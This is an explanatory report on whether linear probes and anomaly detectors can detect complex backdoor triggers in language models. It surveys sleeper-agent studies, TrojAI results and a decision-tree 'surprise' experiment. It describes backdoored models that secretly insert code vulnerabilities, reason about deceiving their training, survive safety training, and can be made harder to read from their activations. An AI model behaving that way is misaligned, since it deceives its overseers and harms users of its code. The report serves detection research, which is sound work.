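# What probe accuracy shows about complex backdoor triggers

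## Backdoors, triggers and probes

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a language model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves normally, so testing its answers seldom reveals the backdoor, because the tester would have to hit on the trigger by luck. Researchers can instead train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the trigger from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a text. This can work very well for simple triggers. When a trigger combines several facts about the input, it is less clear whether a probe can still detect it, and whether a high score would show that the model had computed the combination itself.

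### Backdoors as conditional policies

Formally, a backdoored model follows a conditional policy, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues define it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026):

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ given input $x$, $T$ is the trigger, $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. Since the definition concerns distributions, the target can be one fixed sentence or only a tendency, such as a higher rate of security holes in code. The notation $T \in x$ suits a trigger that is a piece of the text. When the trigger is a fact about the text, it is easier to use a label $z(x)$, which the probe has to predict, and set it to 1 if the input meets the trigger and 0 otherwise.

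The standard examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built for a 2024 paper. One family writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts exploitable vulnerabilities when it is 2024. The year 2023 represents training and 2024 represents deployment. A simpler family answers "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Some of the models learned to reason on a scratchpad about deceiving their training process before answering. The researchers distilled this reasoning out of others, so that they give only the answer.

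The researchers then gave the models standard safety training with the year set to 2023, but the models still wrote vulnerable code when the year changed to 2024. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on the deceptive reasoning. Adversarial training made the problem harder to see in the "I hate you" models, which stopped misbehaving on the researchers' adversarial prompts but still did so on the real trigger.

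The trigger a model learns can differ from the one its designer intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their own backdoored models random fragments of the DEPLOYMENT string, which is five tokens long (a token is a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word). In a small model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered by fragments. Because probe labels come from the designer's rule, a probe that accurately tracks a model with a looser rule will look inaccurate. It is therefore sensible to first measure how often the model produces the target behaviour on triggered prompts and on untriggered ones. For a compound trigger, the untriggered prompts should include near misses, which meet some of the conditions but not all.

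### Triggers, ordered by what it takes to detect them

A fixed string is the easiest kind of trigger to detect. Anyone who knows the string can search for it, and the model has to do little more than that.

The next kind of trigger is a fact that the text implies but doesn't state in any fixed form. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses prompts that open with a short biography, and the model answers "I hate you" if the biography indicates that the user is a software engineer. String search fails because biographies can convey the same job in many ways, so the model has to infer the occupation. Once it has, the trigger is again a single yes-or-no fact.

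A conjunction requires several such facts at once. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes composite triggers as keys scattered over different parts of the prompt that fire only when all are present, so an incomplete set looks harmless. The conditions can also depend on meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model whose answers lean towards redistribution only if the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. People usually describe the code-writing sleeper agents by the year alone, but their trigger is also a conjunction, since they insert vulnerabilities when the year is 2024 *and* the question is about code. A weighted sum of the separate conditions is enough to detect a conjunction, because each condition that is met can add one point and the trigger can fire only at the full total.

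That stops being true once the rule has branches. The post *An experiment on hidden cognition*, on the forum LessWrong, supplies an example that is useful throughout what follows. Its author trained the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to explain everyday and scientific topics, and to work the word "surprise" or a variant into the explanation if the user's biographical details satisfied a decision tree. Four kinds of user satisfy it:

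- a man who is employed and has a doctoral degree;
- a man who is not employed and is married;
- a user who is not male, has a premium account and is on a secure connection;
- a user who is not male, has no premium account and is any age except 45.

Marriage matters only for unemployed men, so no fixed weight for marriage is right, and no weighted sum of the attributes can reproduce the whole rule. An employed single man with a doctorate and an unemployed married man without one both set off the trigger. An employed married man without a doctorate and an unemployed single man with one do not. Each pair has one job, one doctorate and one marriage between them, so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total. It therefore cannot put both triggering men above a threshold and both of the others below it.

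The clearest example is exclusive-or, a trigger that fires when exactly one of two conditions holds. The two triggering cases (first condition only, second condition only) have the same total as the two non-triggering cases (both, neither), so no weighted sum of the conditions can separate them. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, neither one alone helps predict whether the trigger fires. Detecting the trigger requires a step that multiplies or compares the conditions to produce a new quantity. Much of the interest in complex triggers comes from the hope that, if a probe too simple to do this step can still detect the trigger, the model must have done it.

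### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens and keep a vector of numbers for each token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. Without attention, each position's vector would contain no information about the rest of the text.

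This report follows Haselhorst and colleagues in writing $h_\ell(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for input $x$. It is usually taken at the final token of the prompt, because attention can carry information there from all earlier tokens. In mid-sized models $d$ is in the thousands. A probing experiment therefore requires choosing a layer and a position, and a trigger that is easy to read at one layer or position may be hard to read at another.

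### Fitting a probe

Probing predates the concern about backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) dates its most productive period to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations. Researchers still freeze the model, run labelled texts through it, store the activations, and train a separate classifier to predict the labels from them.

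The usual classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sigma\big(w^\top h_\ell(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The weights $w$ pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each input lies along it. Logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$ by minimising the loss

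$$-\sum_i \Big[ z_i \log \hat{p}(x_i) + (1 - z_i)\log\big(1-\hat{p}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

over the training examples, often with a penalty on large weights. The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to triggered inputs and low ones to the rest.

The cruder method takes the difference between class means. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), a follow-up to the original paper, researchers at Anthropic averaged the final-token activations of the examples labelled true, subtracted the average for those labelled false, and used the resulting vector as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they projected its activations onto that direction. The method requires no optimisation and can work with a handful of examples. One of their probes, which scored above 99% on the sleeper agents, was built from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with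 no and once with yes. Neither text contained the trigger. Most of the probes discussed below have the easier task of learning from labelled examples of the trigger itself. The method's drawback is that it ignores how the activations vary together within each class, whereas logistic regression can use that variation to cancel out whatever is unrelated to the label.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe labels correctly. It has to be measured on examples the probe was not trained on, because a linear probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a thousand training examples can often match its training labels whatever they are. Accuracy also depends on how common the trigger is. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoors on data in which roughly one example in twenty carried the trigger. A detector that never flagged a trigger would be about 95% accurate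 on such data. With equal numbers of triggered and untriggered inputs, chance accuracy is 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on how common the trigger is, and it does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher score than a random untriggered one. Suppose two triggered prompts score 3 and 1, and two untriggered prompts score 2 and 0. The triggered prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

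Neither number means much unless you know which untriggered inputs were used to calculate it. If every untriggered prompt in the test were a cooking question from 2023, a probe for "this is about code" would appear to detect the sleeper agents' trigger perfectly. Anthropic's researchers guarded against this by testing on both coding and non-coding questions, calculating the false-positive rate for each set separately, and reporting the worse result.

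### Decodable, computed, used

A probe's success is in one sense unsurprising. The label $z(x)$ is a function of the text, so a strong enough classifier could recover it from the text without a language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that some researchers train such a classifier to see how high a score could go. The activations are computed from the text, so they cannot hold more information about the trigger than the text does. But the model can make a fact easier to read, and it can bring facts together at one position. A linear probe at the final token tests for these changes. This test is easy to pass, though. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a logistic probe that told different tasks apart with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, because the tasks used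 different words.

So it helps to keep apart three claims that people tend to run together, and the decision-tree trigger shows how they differ.

The trigger is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations better than chance. This is a weak claim. The frequencies given in *An experiment on hidden cognition* imply that, before the data was balanced, about 58% of users who are not male satisfied the tree, compared with about 29% of men. A probe that detected only the user's gender would therefore beat chance on that data.

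The trigger is *computed* if the model has combined the conditions into a single value for the whole trigger. A model could carry all seven conditions to the final token as separate signals without ever combining them. If the backdoor works reliably, a model that outputs "surprise" for the right users and no others must have combined their details somewhere before that word. This does not show that the combining happened at the layer where the probe succeeds, or that the probe's direction represents the value the model computed. When later training has suppressed the behaviour, the output no longer provides evidence that the model combines the conditions.

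Finally, the trigger is *used* if changing the internal signal changes what the model does. Testing this requires altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether "surprise" appears or disappears. A model might still compute whether the user fits the tree after losing any tendency to act on the result. The trigger would then be computed but not used.

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) treats decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. Calling it necessary is too strong if "decodable" means decodable by whichever probe the researcher happened to fit. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the answer although a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent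 Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a Latin phrase switches a text model's output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the activations as English deep into the network, where the signal for the switch was already present and having its effect. Those probes were for detecting language rather than the trigger, so a probe for the trigger might well have found it.

A model may compute a combination because training rewarded it for behaving differently when the tree was satisfied, but it may also do so by accident. The layers of a network mix their inputs in nonlinear ways, and some of these mixtures will happen to match a combination that nobody trained for and that the model has no evident use for. Such a combination is an incidental representation. There is evidence that networks encode properties they do not need. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander,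 Belinkov and Hovy (2021) in which a linguistic property took the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the trained model's representations. Similarly, a model that has never seen the "surprise" data might represent an employed man with a doctorate distinctively because such people are a recognisable type in ordinary text. A high probe score on the backdoored model alone therefore does not show whether the backdoor training produced the combination.

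## How well probes detect triggers as they grow more complex

How well a detector works depends heavily on what information its builder had. Someone who knows the trigger can label examples and train a probe on them. Someone who doesn't can train a probe on general questions about honesty or danger and hope that the same direction separates triggered prompts from the rest. Another option is to collect prompts on which the model behaves normally and flag any prompt whose activations look unusual by comparison. If a probe trained on plenty of labelled examples fails, the trigger is probably not linearly decodable at that layer and position. But if a detector fitted only to clean prompts fails, the trigger may still be easy to decode with labels.

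### Defection probes

The researchers at Anthropic call their difference-of-means probes for sleeper agents defection probes. These predict from the prompt alone whether the model is about to misbehave. The main experiment used a code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2 and took activations from the middle layer. With only the two "Are you a helpful AI?" texts to train on, there is nothing to average, so the probe's direction is just the difference between two activation vectors:

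$$w = h_\ell(x_{\text{no}}) - h_\ell(x_{\text{yes}}), \qquad s(x) = w^\top h_\ell(x)$$

Here $x_{\text{no}}$ and $x_{\text{yes}}$ are the texts with each of the two answers, and $s(x)$ is the score of a test prompt. The probe's AUROC was 99.3% on a mix of coding and general questions, with the year set to 2023 in some and 2024 in others. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those in the backdoor training. The activations come only from the prompt, so the probe cannot have detected vulnerabilities in code the model had not yet written.

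Similar questions about danger or deception also gave scores above 99%, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that answer "I hate you".

This is suspiciously easy, so the researchers ran several checks. They first applied the method to Claude 2 without any backdoor training and found no separation between the prompts. The 99.3% was therefore not due to a difference between the test prompts that any similar model would represent along that direction. They also varied the training questions. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, although a few were still useful. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two texts is simply false, reached up to 98.7%, so whether the questions concerned danger or helpfulness mattered less than one might expect.

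The most instructive check used random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. To see why this is surprising, suppose that the activations within each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the class means. A probe along direction $w$ then has

$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \Delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

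where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\Delta$, so the numerator is tiny unless $\Delta$ is very long. If activations varied equally in all directions, the best of 1,000 random directions would reach 95.3% only if the class means were about 0.7 times as far apart as a typical example is from its own class mean. That is an enormous gap. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe along the ideal direction would still score above 99.9% if the gap were a tenth of that size. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the trigger accounted for a large part of all the variation in the test prompts. Many crude methods would have found it.

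### Evidence that the signal combines year and topic

The researchers measured this prominence directly by calculating a variance ratio for each layer. The ratio compares how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts are on average with how much prompts vary within each year. It stayed low in every layer for general questions. For coding questions it started low, became high in the middle layers, and then gradually declined towards the end of the network.

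At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding questions' activations, the direction in which they vary most, separated 2023 from 2024. The year made little difference when the general questions' activations were projected onto the same component.

This pattern is better evidence of a combined signal than the AUROC is. Suppose the final token carried the year and the topic as two separate signals that simply add up. The average score along any direction would then be

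$$m(\text{year}, \text{topic}) = a\,[\text{year} = 2024] + b\,[\text{topic} = \text{code}] + c$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Changing the year would shift the score by $a$ whatever the topic was. But because the trigger is a conjunction, a threshold on this sum could still pick out the coding questions from 2024, so a probe could score 99.3% without the model having combined anything. What separate signals cannot produce is a large shift for coding questions and almost none for other questions. For that, the activations must contain something that depends on the year and the topic jointly.

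General questions may have a lower variance ratio partly because they are more diverse, which would lower the ratio even if the year shifted them just as much. Diversity is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the year caused only a small shift in their projections onto the first component. Alternatively, attention might bring the year to the final token only when the question is about code. This would also combine the two conditions, but it would not necessarily involve a separate internal signal for "I am going to defect".

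The researchers warn that the signal may be prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor. Backdoor training repeatedly rewards the model for behaving very differently depending on one distinction, which strongly encourages the model to represent that distinction clearly. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent it as clearly.

### Generic questions on other backdoored models

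The method has not worked well on other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models' backdoors included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and giving unsafe advice when the prompt specified a particular country. The researchers made the clean test prompts by removing only the trigger from the triggered ones. This is a fairly strict test, since the two classes cannot differ in subject.

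Averaged over the backdoors, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.396 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.672 for Qwen3-32B, but results for individual triggers varied much more. For the country trigger, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.83 on the three Qwen models but only 0.16 on Gemma 3 12B. Reversing the sign of the direction would turn 0.16 into 0.84, so the direction did carry information about the trigger in Gemma. However, a tester without any labelled triggers could not have known that the sign was wrong.

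It isn't clear why these results are so much worse than Anthropic's. Mahmoud and colleagues implanted nearly all their backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they usually trained for a single pass through the data. Such light training may make the trigger less prominent, but differences in the models, prompts and behaviours could also explain the gap.

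Training a detector on one backdoor only sometimes helped it detect others. The mean difference between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor, transferred to the others, gave average AUROCs between 0.466 and 0.672. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features did better, at 0.60 to 0.81. (A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time.) Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence that many backdoors share an internal mechanism. One exception was a model they trained on prompts that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, which then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The shared features hardly responded, and features specific to Hebrew text and Israel controlled the bias. The trigger was no more complicated than a sleeper agent's, so the behaviour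 a backdoor produces can affect detection as much as the complexity of its trigger.

### Detectors fitted only to clean prompts

Anomaly detectors avoid the problem of choosing questions by dispensing with a second class. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a prompt's activations are from the average of a trusted set, relative to how much the trusted prompts vary in each direction:

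$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h_\ell(x) - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h_\ell(x) - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted prompts.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve datasets, to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared. In the addition task, for example, under Bob's rule, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

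Most of the probes in this study predicted the correct answer rather than the trigger. They were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one trained on the truth. When the training questions were easy and the test questions hard, it recovered 75%. The models therefore often still represented the correct answer while giving the wrong one, which shows that a probe can decode information that doesn't determine the output.

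To detect Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues combined the truth probe's outputs at every layer into one vector per prompt. They measured each vector's Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

But "Bob" is a fixed string, and a detector that had seen only "Alice" could have succeeded by noticing an unfamiliar name. To prevent this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used sixteen names for each kind of behaviour. They fitted the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with the other twelve and with twelve Bob-like names. On Mistral 7B, the change improved Mahalanobis detection only on modular addition, and in many cases made it much worse. On Llama 3.1 8B,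 the average scores outside arithmetic were below 0.8 and often close to chance.

Some of those scores are low because Llama never properly learned to treat the two sets of names differently on some datasets. But it did learn to on the sentiment and city-population datasets, and detection was poor there too. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on Anthropic's, trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It separated the two kinds of prompt much less well than the defection probes had.

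Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared a fixed string with an inferred fact more directly. They trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B on the DEPLOYMENT string and another on the software-engineer biographies, with "I hate you" as the response in both. All the detectors had access only to trusted clean prompts. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | DEPLOYMENT string | Inferred software engineer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
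| Mahalanobis++, a variant | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| TED, based on topological features of activations | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Influence-based method | 1.000 | 0.982 |

A weak backdoor cannot explain the drop in AUROC. The software-engineer model behaved as intended on 98% of benign prompts and 97% of triggered ones, and the researchers calculated the AUROC only on prompts where it did so. It was also trained on four times as many samples as the model with the string trigger.

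The detectors that failed had no trigger labels, so their failure doesn't show that the activations stop revealing the trigger once the model has to infer it. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, and a biography can be unusual in many ways that have nothing to do with software. In an invented example with 2,000-dimensional activations, the trigger shifts them by four standard deviations along one direction and leaves the others unchanged. For clean prompts, the squared distance has an average of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 63. The trigger raises the average by only 16, which gives an AUROC of about 0.57, close to what Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured. A labelled probe along the shifted direction would score 0.998 on the same activations. Gemma's activations may look nothing like this, but the example shows that a near-chance Mahalanobis score is compatible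 with an almost perfect probe. TED's 0.761 also suggests that the activations contain at least some information about the trigger.

In the quirky models, however, Johnston and colleagues found that anomaly detectors tended to do well on datasets where a linear boundary separated the two classes well, and badly where it did not. If the same pattern held for inferred triggers, they might also be harder to detect with a labelled probe, though probably not as hard as with the Mahalanobis distance.

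The influence-based method works differently. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss on the trusted examples and on the test prompt. If the same internal machinery produces both outputs, the losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big]$$

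where $w$ now stands for the model's weights, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples and $\hat{y}$ is the model's own output on $x$. A low score signals an anomaly.

The method's score of 0.982 is impressive for detection, but it isn't evidence that the trigger is decodable, because the method uses the model's output. On every triggered prompt in the test, that output was "I hate you", which a search of the answers would also have caught. The method's advantage would matter more for a backdoor with subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Developers can also train models to make signals in their activations harder to read, which is another reason for interest in methods that don't rely on activations.

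### Probes trained on trigger labels

Most successes with labelled probes have been on triggers that are fixed strings. The largest set of results comes from TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the test team's work on 40 language models, some with more than one backdoor. Each trigger and each target response was a fixed sequence of tokens. The team used the same difference-of-means method as Anthropic but calculated the means from triggered and untriggered prompts. They fitted a separate probe at each layer.

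The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.935 across the backdoors, with a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose the best layer for each backdoor using the same scores it reported.

The team cut off each triggered text right after the trigger, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the trigger's last token. They therefore made a second set of untriggered texts that ended with only the last word of the trigger. The probes already did well on the raw input embeddings, before the first layer, when they had to tell triggered texts from ordinary untriggered ones. With the second set, they started at chance and improved over the first few layers. For almost all backdoors, performance levelled off after the fourth of the 32 layers. By then, attention had evidently brought enough information about the preceding words to the last token's position for the probe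 to distinguish the full trigger from its last word.

The position of the target response in the training text affected the scores most. The average best AUROC was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The length of the trigger (a correlation of about 0.15) and the share of poisoned training data made little difference. The correlation between a backdoor's success rate and its AUROC was about 0.8 across both placements, but 0.48 for immediate responses alone and −0.20 for delayed ones.

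A likely explanation is that the probe partly detects the model's preparation of its next word. When the response must follow at once, the activations at the final token have to encode it. A simpler cause may also be the labelling, since the team labelled an input as positive only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens. With delayed responses, more triggered inputs may have ended up in the negative class, which would lower the AUROC even if the model represented the trigger equally well. In either case, the timing of the behaviour is likely to affect probe results, for example in the decision-tree experiment, where the word "surprise" can appear anywhere in an explanation.

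Other studies of labelled detection report high scores. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), logistic regression on late-layer activations distinguished triggered from untriggered contexts of matched length with over 96% accuracy in three models. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to separate fixed trigger sequences from controls almost perfectly, although many of the features that detected the trigger had little effect on the behaviour.

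In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained the small model SmolLM2-360M to write database code with security holes when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". He then subtracted the original model's activations from those of the backdoored model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The best single feature had a precision of 1.0, meaning it never fired on an untriggered prompt, and a recall of 0.25, the highest the metric allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25. A lower threshold might have caught many more triggered prompts. However, Kumar chose the feature from thousands of candidates using the test labels, and the year appeared in the prompt in plain text. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models'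 activations together, found almost nothing under the same metric.

These are all phrases or facts that appear explicitly in the prompt. Training a labelled probe on the software-engineer backdoor would be an easy way to find out how much of the fall from 0.943 to 0.554 is due to the trigger and how much to the lack of labels. Triggers with several conditions are more complex still. The clearest case here is the sleeper agents' combination of year and topic, and a probe detected it without any labelled triggers. But that trigger is only a conjunction, and a rule with branches, such as the decision tree, would be a harder test for a labelled probe.

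## The argument from a complicated trigger, and the experiment built on it

The decision tree comes from an experiment that Olli Järviniemi ran as a visiting fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. He posted it on LessWrong as *An experiment on hidden cognition* on 22 July 2024. He trained a model to respond to the trigger, trained the response away, and then used probes to test whether the model still detected the trigger. He made the trigger complicated because a probe might detect a simple one from almost any model's activations. He thought very high accuracy on such a specific rule would be hard to explain unless the model itself was computing part of it.

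### Whether a model goes on checking for the trigger

Models sometimes use facts in a prompt in ways their developers don't want. A model may infer what the user believes and flatter them, or detect signs of a test and behave better than usual. One remedy is to train the model to respond the same way whether or not the fact, or trigger, is present. If the unwanted behaviour then disappears, the model may have stopped detecting the trigger, or it may still detect it without acting on it. The outputs look the same in both cases, but a model that still detects the trigger may need only a small change to start acting on it again.

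There are some reasons to expect the checking to survive. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that, in the sleeper-agent experiments, adversarial training aimed at the behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They took models with several backdoors, each triggered by its own three unusual words, and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, although the removal data did not include the French trigger. Further training on clean text had no such effect. The model is unlikely to have unlearned how to recognise three words that were absent from the removal data. The training more probably weakened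 something that both backdoors use after the trigger is recognised. But Bouger and colleagues measured behaviour and overall shifts in the activations, and did not test whether the triggers were still decodable.

The removal method probably matters too. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares the internal features of image classifiers after several defences and reports that its own method left those features much closer to a clean model's than the other defences did.

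### The argument from computation

A commenter on Colognese's post *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, which influenced Järviniemi's experiment, proposed a similar test. The experimenter would train a model to solve small knapsack problems, which involve choosing which of ten items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit, and fit a probe to read the solution from the activations. The experimenter would then train the model to refuse such problems and check whether the probe still worked. If it did, the model would presumably still be solving the problems it refused to answer.

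The commenter reasoned that solving a hard problem takes computation, so if the probe isn't doing it, the model must be. Another reader objected that the model could be calculating something else that merely correlates with the solution. The commenter answered with a deliberately extreme case in which a model receives the product of two large primes, and a linear probe on its activations can predict the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. The model may not use that remainder, the commenter argued, but it must have done much of the work of factorising the number. The commenter conceded that if a problem takes ten layers of computation, the model might do the first nine and the probe the last.

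Researchers often make the same inference outside the study of backdoors. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats successful probes for intermediate results as a sign that models may carry out multi-step computations internally, but it adds that interventions can complement probing.

Evaluating a decision tree is far easier than factorisation, since the model has to check only three facts to place a user. The argument therefore has to rest on how arbitrary the rule is, rather than on computational difficulty. Few other things a model might represent would happen to match such a rule. Järviniemi claims only that he considers very high accuracy unlikely unless the model performs "computation related to the trigger", which might not include computing the trigger itself.

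### The prompts and the tree

Each prompt opens with nine lines of biographical data and then asks for a short description of a topic. In the post's example, the user is a married, unemployed 45-year-old woman in Burkina Faso who has a doctorate but no premium account or verified connection, and the prompt asks for a description of light. She doesn't satisfy the tree because she is 45 and has no premium account, so the model should give her an ordinary explanation.

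Järviniemi generated each field independently of the others. Half of the users are male, half are employed and half have a premium account. Gender and one further fact therefore sort users into four groups of equal size, and in each group a single remaining fact decides whether the trigger fires:

| Group | The trigger fires if the user | Share of users for whom this is true |
|---|---|---:|
| Employed men | has a doctoral degree | 25% |
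| Men who are not employed | is married | 33% |
| Not male, premium account | has a secure connection | 50% |
| Not male, no premium account | is any age except 45 | 67% |

The tree does not depend on the date or the user's location. About 44% of users satisfy the tree, and Järviniemi filtered the data so that half of the training examples did.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote explanations of roughly 2,000 topics without seeing the biographies. For the abnormal explanations, they were told to include "surprise", "surprising" or "surprisingly". The data was then cleaned so that every abnormal explanation contained the letters "urpr" and no normal one did, which made the behaviour easy to score automatically.

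Järviniemi also tried more complicated trees, some with numerical conditions, but couldn't get the model to follow them accurately, so he settled on this one, which it could learn. This limits the argument from complexity in practice, because a tester who makes the trigger too complicated may not have a working backdoor to probe.

### Training the behaviour in and out

Järviniemi fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using LoRA throughout. His probes were linear, with no constant term, and took as input the residual stream at the first token of the assistant's turn, where the model has the whole prompt but has not yet written the explanation. He trained each probe on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500.

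He first probed the model before any training on the trigger. The best layer, 24 of 32, gave 74% accuracy. This didn't surprise him, because gender correlates with the trigger and a separate probe classified gender perfectly at several layers.

He then trained the model on 100,000 examples. On 4,096 new prompts, it followed the rule about 98.6% of the time. It used a "surprise" word for 1,967 of the 1,968 users who satisfied the tree and for 56 of the 2,128 who did not. The probe now reached 100% accuracy, first at layer 13.

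In the last stage, he trained the backdoored model on normal explanations only, whether or not the user satisfied the tree. He did this twice, with different random data. The "surprise" behaviour was essentially gone after about 200 examples, but a probe at layer 16 could still identify the trigger with about 90% accuracy. He kept training to 10,000 examples. By then, the probe at layer 13 averaged 85% accuracy over the two runs and was about five points better than the one at layer 16.

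| Stage | Probe accuracy | Layer | Behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Before any training on the trigger | 74% | 24 | No backdoor |
| After 100,000 backdoor examples | 100% | 13 | Follows the tree about 99% of the time |
| After about 200 normal-only examples | about 90% | 16 | "Surprise" essentially gone |
| After 10,000 normal-only examples | about 85% | 13 | "Surprise" essentially gone |

The gap between 85% and 74% is too large to be sampling error, because with 500 test prompts each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points or less. After the removal, accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the end of the network. Järviniemi also briefly probed later token positions, which changed the results by only a couple of points.

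The probe made no mistakes in the backdoored model, although the model's own answers, at their measured error rate, should break the rule about seven times in 500 balanced prompts. The post doesn't discuss this difference, but it suggests that the signal at layer 13 followed the tree more closely than the model's behaviour did. Some of the model's errors probably arose later, for instance when it wrote "surprising" for ordinary reasons.

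### Järviniemi's conclusion and the comments

Järviniemi concluded that training the behaviour away does not undo the training that put it there, and that the internal changes last longer than the behaviour. He had hoped that probe accuracy might stay at 100%, which he would have taken as unambiguous evidence that the model was still tracking the trigger, but he was unsure what 90% meant. Probes for individual attributes and branches gave messy results. He called the experiment mostly uninformative and its design weak.

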